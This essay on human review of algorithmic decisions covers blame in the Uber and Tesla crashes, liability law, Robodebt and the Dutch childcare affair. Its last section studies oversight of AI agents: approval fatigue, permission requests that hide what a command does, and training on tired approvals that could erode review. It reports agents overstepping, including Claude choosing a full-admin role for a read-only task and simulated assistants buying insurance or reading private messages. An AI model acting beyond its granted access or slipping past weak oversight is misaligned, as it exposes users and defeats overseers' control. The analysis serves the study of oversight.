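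Prosecutors charged only one of them. In March 2019 they decided that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous* (2019), and the following year they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that her lawyer blamed Uber for having her work without a second employee in the car, while the prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only".

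Vasquez partly fits Elish's description, because Uber designed the job, made it harder to do safely and escaped prosecution. It reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. But Vasquez had more control than people who serve as moral crumple zones usually have. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. She was negligent, and Uber had also given her a job people are known to do badly.

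The second case went differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car.

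In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and left most of the responsibility with McGee. According to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026), it ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Electrek reports that she found the trial evidence "more than supported" it.

Tesla has appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues on Tesla's side that there is no basis for punishing the company when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026) reported in September that the victims reply that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. In the latest filing, from November, Tesla again blames McGee's recklessness (Curley,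 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeals court has not yet ruled.

Awad and Levine had predicted that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when the driver and the car both made mistakes. The Miami jury put about two thirds of the responsibility on the driver, but it didn't absolve Tesla. One explanation is that lawyers at a trial can spend weeks showing jurors how the car was designed, while newspaper readers get no such explanation. Another is that the legal questions were different. In Tempe, prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime, which is much easier to prove against a woman looking at her phone than against a company with poor procedures. In Miami, the jurors could divide responsibility by percentage.

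### Blame at work

Most failed reviews will never reach a court or a newspaper. If an officer wrongly stops a payment, the person most likely to respond is her manager, and the evidence is weakest on what managers do in these cases.

In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers, six in healthcare, five in banking and five in jobs where software set schedules or recommended decisions. The paper calls the bankers "explainers-of-record", because software approved or refused loans and the bankers had to tell customers why. One said customers are "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two described customers whose bankruptcies followed medical bills or natural disasters. The refusals seemed wrong to these bankers, but they had few ways to enter their objections in the system.

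Lee and colleagues use "accountability-authority asymmetry" to describe jobs in which workers answer for decisions that software has partly or wholly made. The concept is close to Elish's moral crumple zone but covers ordinary refusals as well as disasters. The bankers have less power than the benefits officer, who can override a score.

A recruitment director's comments are more relevant to her. His team had to explain rejecting the AI's recommendation, but not accepting it. The mock jurors applied much the same rule to doctors. An officer in that position learns that overriding is the risky choice, even if her manager never punishes anyone.

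These workers describe customers' anger and colleagues' expectations. None of the accounts that Lee and colleagues quote is about a worker whose employer disciplined her for the software's mistake. The psychiatrists in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* do not provide such evidence either. One predicted that if a patient died after a psychiatrist had trusted the machine, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault". Detroit did discipline the detective in the Williams case, but that is a single example, and the detective had also misled a prosecutor.

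### How liability rules could move blame

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the maker withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

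The directive also says that a maker owes the victim no less because somebody else's act or omission contributed to the harm. This rule does the most to stop makers from avoiding liability by blaming a reviewer. Tesla's compensation bill in Florida reflected its 33% share of the blame. Under the European rule, a maker in the same position would owe the victims all of the compensation and would have to try to recover some of it from the driver. A company whose diagnostic software was defective could not reduce a patient's claim by arguing that the doctor should have noticed the error.

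The directive won't help the man whose benefits stopped, because it covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Those are the usual harms when an office wrongly refuses a payment, a loan or a job.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have done little to fill that gap for decisions that a person reviewed. It would have helped people sue for carelessness by letting courts presume that a company's failings had caused the AI's output. But the draft's preamble left out cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person assessed it before acting, on the reasoning that the harm could be traced to the person in the usual way. If the officer confirmed the software's recommendation, her signature would probably have taken the case outside the directive, much as a reviewer can take a decision outside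 Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement.

Without it, the claimant depends on national law. Many legal systems make employers pay for mistakes their staff make at work, so he would normally sue the office, and the officer would risk losing her job rather than having to pay damages herself.

Lawmakers can also move blame back towards the person. A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems. It stalled in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor could bring it back. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to throw out the Tesla verdict or cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, arguing that huge awards discourage useful inventions. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied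 that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The lawyers have an obvious interest, but their argument fits Tempe, where Uber relied on a human to brake although the car could have braked itself.

### What would settle it

To test how the public assigns blame, someone should repeat Awad and Levine's experiment with a benefits officer and vary how much control she had. Some participants would read that she had 20 minutes and a full file, others that she had two minutes and only a score, and others that no officer was involved. All of them would divide the blame among the officer, if there was one, her manager, the head of the agency and the software company. The results would count against Elish's claim if the officer with two minutes got hardly any blame, or if the company got as much blame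 with an officer as without one.

To study how employers assign blame, researchers would need disciplinary records from offices that use such software, including cases in which nobody was punished. They could compare staff who wrongly followed the software with staff who wrongly overrode it, and both with staff who made similar mistakes without the software. A panel that didn't know the outcome of each case could judge what a competent person would have done in the time available. Unions and professional insurers may already hold some of these records.

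A full list of lawsuits, settlements and prosecutions after failures of supervised systems would be useful for studying how courts assign blame, especially if it recorded each party's share of responsibility and what each actually paid. The payments matter because in *Benavides* the party with a third of the responsibility was held liable for $243 million. Settlements are usually secret, which hides many cases in which a company agreed to pay, so a count based only on published judgments would make individuals look more exposed than they are.

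## Do review requirements help poor systems get adopted?

Lawsuits and disciplinary records only concern systems already in use. Green also claims that review requirements lead agencies to adopt poor algorithms that they would otherwise have fixed or dropped. If he is right, the benefits officer can do harm even when she makes no mistakes, because the office would not have the software without her.

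Suppose 20 towns are considering fraud-detection software that makes worse decisions than their own staff. Under a law requiring an officer to review each case, 12 towns buy it. If only 7 would have bought it without the law, the law led 5 more towns to adopt a bad system. But if all 12 would have bought it anyway and let it stop payments without review, the law did not increase adoption, and the officers may have saved some claimants from the software's errors.

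To show that review requirements help poor systems get adopted, we need evidence that people like the idea of a reviewer, that her presence changes what the people with power over adoption decide about a poor system, and that the agency has no other way of getting that system accepted. There is a lot of evidence on the first point and very little on the other two.

### Does a promised reviewer win people over?

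In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin showed Americans short descriptions of government decisions, from pothole repairs to prisoner parole. Each description gave an error rate between 10% and 50%. Participants used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Software, with a professional hired to oversee it | +8.94 |
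| Software, and the public is told | −3.86 |
| People without software | −8.72 |
| Software, with no overseer and no notice | −26.39 |

The overseen software did better than human officials with the same range of error rates. Having an overseer instead of a notice made the most difference for parole, policing and healthcare, and no significant difference for potholes. Waldman and Martin had expected the benefit to shrink as decisions became more important.

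Participants' ratings of the software fell by about 11 points for each extra ten percentage points of error, and were about 11 points higher when the software had an overseer rather than a notice. So they rated software that was wrong 20% of the time and had an overseer about as highly as software that was wrong 10% of the time and came with a notice. Compared with having neither, an overseer offset about 30 percentage points of error.

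This looks like false assurance, but participants may have been reasoning sensibly. The descriptions mentioned the error rate before the professional overseer, so participants could have assumed that he would reduce it. They could also have valued having someone to complain to. They were not told whether he could change a decision. The 294 people who rated the software were paid online workers, not a representative sample.

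*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether human involvement makes up for a system's faults. In December 2019, the researchers showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of systems for processing work visas or parking permits and asked which they preferred. The systems varied in accuracy (80%, 90% or 99%), cost, openness, the chance to appeal and how much of the decision an administrator made.

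Horvath and colleagues found that people preferred the most human involvement for visas, and for parking permits where officials had little discretion. Where officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people preferred an administrator to make only a quarter of the decision. All these effects were small compared with those of cost and accuracy. There was little sign that human involvement made people mind a system's faults less. The main exception was that people objected less to expensive parking systems when humans were more involved.

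That result is evidence against a strong version of Green's claim, in which the promise of a reviewer stops people caring whether the software works. A weaker version could still be true, in which a reviewer adds a little support to every system, good or bad, and so gets a few bad ones adopted. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because participants had to choose between two systems that both used AI and couldn't reject AI altogether.

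Other work mostly supports the view that a human presence reassures people. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, summarise a 2021 Japanese experiment by Naomi Aoki, in which people trusted AI-assisted decisions significantly more when told that humans remained involved. They also cite British surveys showing a strong preference for AI that advises while an official decides. According to *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, there is strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to adopt AI, but limited evidence that the person reduces its risks. The article adds that these attitudes may change as people get used to AI.

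Notices and impact statements may reassure people less than human review does. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) found that they did not, in general, make companies' decisions seem more legitimate. If that holds for governments too, an agency with a weak system gains more from promising a reviewer than from publishing an assessment.

### From public approval to adoption

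Members of the public rarely choose the software, so their attitudes matter only if officials expect objections and act on them. Pickering and colleagues think politicians are unlikely to embrace AI in sensitive areas if they fear a backlash, and give two examples of opposition changing policy.

In August 2020, days after exam results came out, the British government withdrew the algorithm that had set school leavers' grades. No person had reviewed each grade before pupils received it, so the case fits the idea that systems without reviewers meet more resistance. But pupils could see at once that their grades were lower than their teachers had predicted, and a reviewer who left most of those grades unchanged would probably not have calmed them.

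The other example, Dutch welfare-fraud software, counts against the idea that review requirements help poor systems get adopted. The system, called SyRI, combined government records to flag people who might be committing fraud, and officials then had to investigate each lead. A court in The Hague still stopped it in 2020, because outsiders could not check how it worked and it interfered too much with private life.

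The best evidence that a promise of review helped a system get adopted comes from institutions that said it did. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion when it allowed COMPAS scores in sentencing, and Austria's employment service could include gender in its model only because the software was officially a support tool. Without a reviewer, both systems would have faced a serious legal obstacle.

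Even these cases don't fully show that review requirements help poor systems get adopted. Wisconsin's corrections department was already using COMPAS before the court ruled. In Austria, the promise of review helped the design of the employment service's system get past one law, but the data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, before its planned national launch, and the dispute went to the courts.

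Lawmakers sometimes want oversight to encourage adoption. The AI Act's stated aims include "promoting the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" (In-Mind). More adoption is a benefit if the oversight works. Green's complaint applies only to systems that oversight makes acceptable without improving them.

### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, lets an employer avoid scrutiny by leaving the decision to a person. It requires employers who screen candidates with automated tools to get an independent bias audit of the tools every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. But it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other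 criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply.

Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their recruiters had enough discretion to make them exempt. Employers make that judgement themselves and need not publish it, so outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

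The state comptroller's office found signs of the second problem in an audit published in December 2025. The city department responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two in two years.

These figures show how having a human reviewer can let a tool go unaudited, so a biased tool might stay in use. But the comptroller's audit also suggests that weak enforcement explains some of the missing audits, and neither study counted how many employers used hiring tools before and after the law. Some may have given up their tools to avoid being audited. Estimating the law's effect on adoption would require figures on tool use from employers in New York and in similar cities without such a law.

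Wilson and colleagues saw a similar incentive in the EU's withdrawn AI liability proposal, which did not cover some systems in which a human had a role. They thought the proposal encouraged companies to say a human was "in the loop" without explaining what the person did. It is easier to show that companies have an incentive to use the phrase than to show an effect on what they buy.

### Robodebt: a poor system with less review

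The Robodebt scheme is the clearest evidence that a government may adopt a bad system without promising careful review. Before it began, Australian welfare staff investigated mismatches between tax records and reported income, and could ask employers for payslips. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that they handled about 20,000 cases a year. The department planned about 783,000 for 2016–17, nearly 40 times as many. To reach that number, it cut back the human checking and asked recipients to prove the software wrong.

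The software often spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. The calculation would treat her as earning A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while she claimed benefits. The government later accepted that it had no legal basis for debts calculated in this way. It had unlawfully raised about A$1.8 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people.

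Robodebt shows that a government can introduce a poor system without promising human review. The government introduced it as a budget saving and kept it going for about three years after an outcry in early 2017. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income was not lawful without a change in legislation, and that the cabinet proposal left this advice out. The scheme therefore got past its main obstacle because ministers did not see the legal problem.

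Staff were still formally responsible for checking the debt notices, so Green could reply that some nominal review remained, but nothing suggests that ministers approved the scheme because of it. The case is also the best example for defenders of review. If the law had required an officer to investigate each mismatch as before, the department could not have sent out hundreds of thousands of notices without hiring far more staff.

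### The Dutch childcare benefits affair: a poor system with review

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that gave applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials manually checked the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the officials got no information about why an application had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

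An official looking at such a file knew that the software had flagged it but not why. The affair is therefore good evidence that review can fail, but it does not establish that the promise of review helped the tax authority adopt the model. Parents and most politicians did not know about the model when the authority introduced it, so there were no public objections for that promise to calm. The manual check may have reassured managers or lawyers inside the authority, but showing this would require their records from 2013.

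Some families would still have suffered without the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 parents because they used a particular childminding agency, not because of their scores. The authority also often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, a practice the highest administrative court accepted until 2019. With full automation, the model's errors would have reached families without review by even a poorly informed official, though parents might have discovered the software sooner if it had sent the decisions itself. The case therefore gives little evidence of which systems a government would have adopted without reviewers.

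### Does review slow adoption by raising its cost?

Defenders of review requirements can argue, against Green, that the requirements discourage adoption. Software is attractive mainly because it saves staff time, and reviewing its output uses up some of the time saved. Suppose an officer needs 20 minutes to decide a claim alone. If the law makes her spend 20 minutes checking the software's recommendation, the office saves nothing and has little reason to buy it. Similarly, a haulage company that must keep a driver in every self-driving truck saves little in wages.

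The argument depends on how strictly the law defines review. If the officer can clear a file in two minutes, the office keeps nine tenths of the saving and can still tell claimants that a person checked their case. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, which costs an insurer almost nothing. A weak duty could therefore help a poor system get adopted while a strict one discourages it, so studies of different laws might correctly reach opposite results.

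A strict review duty also makes a well-tested system as expensive to run as a bad one, so it might keep out software that would have made better decisions than the staff. Green's proposal would raise costs too, since agencies would have to run tests and wait for approval, but those costs should fall more heavily on systems that fail the tests.

### How strong is the causal evidence?

Experiments give good evidence that people are more comfortable with software when a person is involved, and the rulings in Wisconsin and Austria's equality law show that institutions sometimes make review a condition of using it. Review requirements have therefore probably helped some poor systems get adopted. There is no good evidence of how many, or that they outnumber the poor systems kept out by the cost of review. Robodebt shows that governments can adopt poor systems without promising careful review, so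 banning such promises would not necessarily stop them.

American states may soon offer a better test. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that human review is becoming the default safeguard in public-sector AI policy, and that states such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building rules that include system inventories, impact assessments and review duties. Researchers could compare what agencies bought before and after such rules with purchases in states without them. They would also have to measure how often the systems were wrong, because a rise in adoption alone could mean that agencies had bought more good software. States that pass these laws may already be keener on AI than others, which would make the comparison harder.

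An experiment on officials would be quicker. Researchers could give several hundred people who buy software for public agencies the same file on a mediocre fraud-detection tool, changing only the details about human review. One group would read that an officer will review each case, another that the tool decides alone, and a third that an officer will review each case at a stated cost. If the promise of review made officials more likely to buy the tool, and they didn't ask for evidence that reviewers catch its errors, Green's claim would have direct support. If the cost put off as many officials as the promise persuaded, the defenders' reading would be at least as plausible.

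## Do the critiques apply to people supervising AI agents?

Most of the reviewers described so far judged one recommendation at a time, such as a risk score or a possible face match. An AI agent gives its supervisor many small decisions instead. Suppose the benefits office replaces its fraud software with an agent that must ask the officer's permission before each of six steps: opening a claim, searching the tax records, comparing incomes, updating the file, stopping the payments and writing to the claimant. She used to get one recommendation per claim. With 200 claims a day, she now gets 1,200 requests, which leaves 24 seconds for each if she does nothing else for eight hours.

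Almost all measurements of people supervising agents are of programmers, who were the first to use them widely. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the public interface to the company's Claude models. Programmers have an advantage over the officer, because they can often run the agent's work and see whether it does what they wanted.

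### What one request shows

An officer reviewing a score can at least see the recommendation that may be wrong. If an AI agent confuses two men with the same name and asks to search the wrong one's tax records, that request and the next few look harmless, and none of them reveals the mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that few people read or understand the permission screens they see when installing an app. People supervising agents face the same problem, and the information they need to judge an action may also lie outside it.

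Approval requests also don't always show what an action does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a short command that runs a script. The command looks routine, but anyone who approves it permits whatever code the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information to judge (some reports are in both groups). Users who switched the requests off accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

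Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Practitioners understood agents mainly through visible signs, such as changes to files and logs, and were less sure how agents made decisions or used data. They wanted to know whether an action was risky and whether it fitted the task they had set. The officer reviewing a score never had to ask whether the software's action fitted the task, because its task was always the same.

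### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. The best figures on it come from Anthropic, which used them to justify asking people less. Its agent for writing and running code, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would make most of these decisions by default on several of its subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work.

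A 97% approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, without spotting a danger. Still, the gap between 3% and 39% suggests that people engage more with a plan they can understand than with a command.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did nothing, but the testers did not know that their response to it was being studied. They blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

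| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding a person to the check would have raised the share it blocked from 89% to about 90%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may be because testers who approve without reading get through more requests, so they make up more of the group late in a session.

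Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want this result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The company does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, so the 89% does not show how well the check distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones. But the testers' result does not depend on how the check performed. They missed six out of seven obvious dangers, which makes them a weak safeguard.

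People can do better under easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of those seven. Their job was easier because they had few requests to review, each was in plain language with the amount or recipient, and more than a third were out of bounds. Some participants may have approved the insurance because they wanted it, so not every approval was necessarily a lapse.

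In Anthropic's February figures, newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which would put them "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

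The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of work steps pass without stepping in. Not every interruption is a form of oversight, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they correct the agent in about three turns out of 100. We can't tell whether that is enough without knowing how often the agent was wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers who watch and interrupt read approval requests less closely, which would mean that they monitor the agent more but review its requests less.

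### How supervising can wear down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the fullest case that the older critiques apply to agents and that agents make the problems worse. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and has no new data.

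A person supervising an AI agent wants it to finish a job for her, but she is also supposed to stop it when it goes wrong. The judges and welfare workers Green discusses did not have quite this conflict, though an officer with a queue of claims to clear comes close. Programmers have a reason to be careful, since they suffer if an agent deletes their files, yet they still approve nearly everything. When a welfare officer's agent makes a mistake, the claimant suffers, so the officer has less reason to be careful.

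The volume of material adds to the problem. To keep track of an agent, a user would have to read its reasoning, tool choices, changes of plan and exchanges with other programs, but the agent produces all this faster than she can read, so she relies on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

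Mitchell and colleagues also apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, and add that beginners who rely on an agent may never learn the work they are meant to supervise. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence comes from self-reports and studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so the claim is less well supported for agents than for colonoscopy, where specialists' detection rates fell after they began working with AI. Some figures from Anthropic do fit the worry, though. The company estimates that a person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones.

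Mitchell and colleagues' most original point is about training. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions and judge agents partly by how often users approve. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because its summary is short and confident. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour such summaries, which make the next user less likely to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it. They call it a potential loop and do not claim to have measured it. Salerno and colleagues give a related warning, based on their interviews and survey, that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. A permission system that learned from a tired user's approvals would ask her for permission less often.

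Green treats the algorithm as finished before the reviewer sees it, so a bad reviewer leaves its errors in place. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, careless review could also make the next version worse, which Green's argument does not cover.

### Their remedies and the objections

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to plan for the supervisor's attention as carefully as for the agent's abilities. They describe six kinds of remedy.

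| Remedy | What it could involve |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | the user records her own view before seeing the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind |
| Fewer and better decisions | the agent has fixed limits, finishes a whole piece of work and shows all the changes together, while software checks anything that needs no judgement |
| Monitoring the supervisor | the employer looks for falling review times or fewer requests for information, and plants errors |
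| Training | the user regularly does the work without AI |
| Workload | the employer enforces breaks and rotates people between tasks |
| Role design | the person who approves the work is not someone who benefits from its approval |

Some of these remedies fit agents badly unless the employer changes what people review. An officer cannot write down her own view before each of 1,200 requests, but she could do it once per claim, before she sees the agent's proposed outcome. Only separating the roles removes the conflict between wanting the job done and checking it, but a programmer working alone has no second person to do the checking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing properly.

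They answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The February figures could support the objection, because experienced users did change how they supervised, but they do not show that the new way catches more errors.

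Others say that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that tired people will not read a better log any more closely, and that a better interface cannot give them breaks or more reasonable quotas. The earlier experiments support their doubts about explanations, which helped little unless people also learned whether their decisions had been right.

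The last objection is that training will make agents reliable enough to need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules still require oversight, and that users' approval is a poor guide for training because people like confident, agreeable answers. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to drop supervision today, but it doesn't settle whether supervision will always be worthwhile. The experiment with dangerous commands suggests that software already does some narrow supervision jobs much better than people clicking through requests.

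### Does checking cancel the time saved?

A different argument comes from research on policing, where forces have begun using general-purpose AI (systems built on language models that attempt almost any task someone can describe) to summarise evidence and draft reports. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, argues that requiring a person to check this work is often incoherent.

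Relins and Birks accept that review can work for a narrow tool. A risk score comes with a known error rate, and the officer can add what she knows about the case without redoing the calculation. But general-purpose AI does the officer's analysis for her. To find an error in a summary of a case file, she has to know what a correct summary would say. An officer who already knows that didn't need the software, and one who doesn't has to read the file, which is the work the software was supposed to save. They conclude that a force can save time only by relaxing its checks.

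The argument is too strong, because checking work is sometimes much faster than doing it. If a summary says that a witness saw a red car and cites the page, an officer can confirm it in seconds. But to confirm that the summary left out nothing important, such as another witness who saw a blue car, she has to read the file. So the argument holds best for omissions, and a police force could test how much it matters by counting what summaries leave out.

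The false assurance critique also applies to people supervising AI agents. An AI agent that proposes stopping a benefit payment may have read twenty records and ignored one. The officer reviewing the proposal can check the records it cites, but to find the one the agent ignored she has to go through the claim herself.

Relins and Birks also doubt that organisations can reserve careful review for high-stakes work. A summary of an incident looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is at risk. The same problem affects the common proposal that agents do low-risk things freely and ask about the rest, since the risk of a step may depend on how somebody later uses the result. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have found ways to evaluate it on specific policing tasks, and they want an independent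 body to oversee that work.

### What agents make easier to check

Human supervision is in some ways easier to defend for AI agents than for bail or benefits decisions. An agent can leave a record of every action, and a second person can review it later or replay the steps. Kasneci and Kasneci want each entry to include the evidence the agent used and the rule that allowed the action. Auditors can also compare the agent's account of its work with the raw log. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends saved checkpoints for code and other actions, because users who can restore earlier files don't have to catch every mistake in advance.

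Irreversible actions also seem to be rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a user whose agent takes 1,000 actions could check eight closely and ignore the rest. The estimate comes from the company's own model, which classified each action separately, so it would miss a series of reversible steps that together did lasting harm. The share would probably be higher in a field like benefits, because resuming a claimant's payments does not undo the harm of missing his rent.

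In software, people can also test an agent's work. Anthropic cautions that its findings may not carry over to fields such as law, medicine or finance, where verifying the work can take as much expertise as doing it. Even in software, Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

A person who examines an agent's finished work can still catch harm that someone clicking through its requests misses. In a UK test incident in July 2026, a human maintainer (the person who decides what goes into a shared software project) refused a harmful change that an agent had proposed.

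Machines can share the checking, but the person may then become the weaker checker. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. In another version, participants wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. A person had approved nine tenths of those that went ahead.

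Participants in all three versions reported feeling highly in control, although the third group blocked far less than the first. The supervisors themselves were falsely assured, so an organisation could not judge its oversight by asking staff whether they felt in control. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study used one scripted day with no real money or messages, and some people joined the third group after random assignment had ended.

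### Who answers for what an agent does?

Requests for approval create records that make the user easy to blame. At Anthropic, for example, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control instead. Anthropic's automated check stopped it. If there had been no check and the employee had approved the request, the log would have shown her name beside a decision that exposed the whole account.

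This case would come close to meeting Elish's conditions for a moral crumple zone. The request may have shown the role's technical name without explaining it, and the employee may have had forty more requests to answer. It would also be hard to call her careless, since 86% of the professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

A fairer rule would hold each party responsible according to how much it controlled. The employee chose the task and approved the request. Her employer decided whether the agent's account could grant administrative powers. The vendor decided what the request displayed, how often requests appeared and whether a check ran in the background. Under this rule, the employer and the vendor would bear most of the responsibility for the billing mistake, and the employee would bear more if the request had clearly displayed the words "full control of every account".

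Each party can shift responsibility to another. The vendor can say the user approved, the employer can say it relied on the vendor's default settings, and the user can say a colleague was going to review the finished work. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that every organisation name somebody who is responsible for the safety of the whole deployed system. That would stop responsibility from passing down the chain to whoever clicked last, though it would not decide a lawsuit.

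Anthropic, however, says that its automated check does not eliminate risk, and recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The advice is reasonable, because a person examining one important change is in a different position from a tester on her fiftieth request. But the experiment did not measure how well people review single important changes, and a user who follows the advice and misses a problem will have accepted responsibility for it.

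### Who checks the companies that make agents?

The benefits office that bought a fraud score decided how its officers would review the scores. With agents, the vendor makes much of that decision through its default settings. Anthropic announced its change on 7 August 2026 and began applying it to new sessions a week later. In October it extended the change to most of its Claude apps. Users could choose another setting. Before the change, the company had compared human reviewers with the automated check, as Green wants agencies to do, but it ran the main comparison itself, and no public body had to approve the result.

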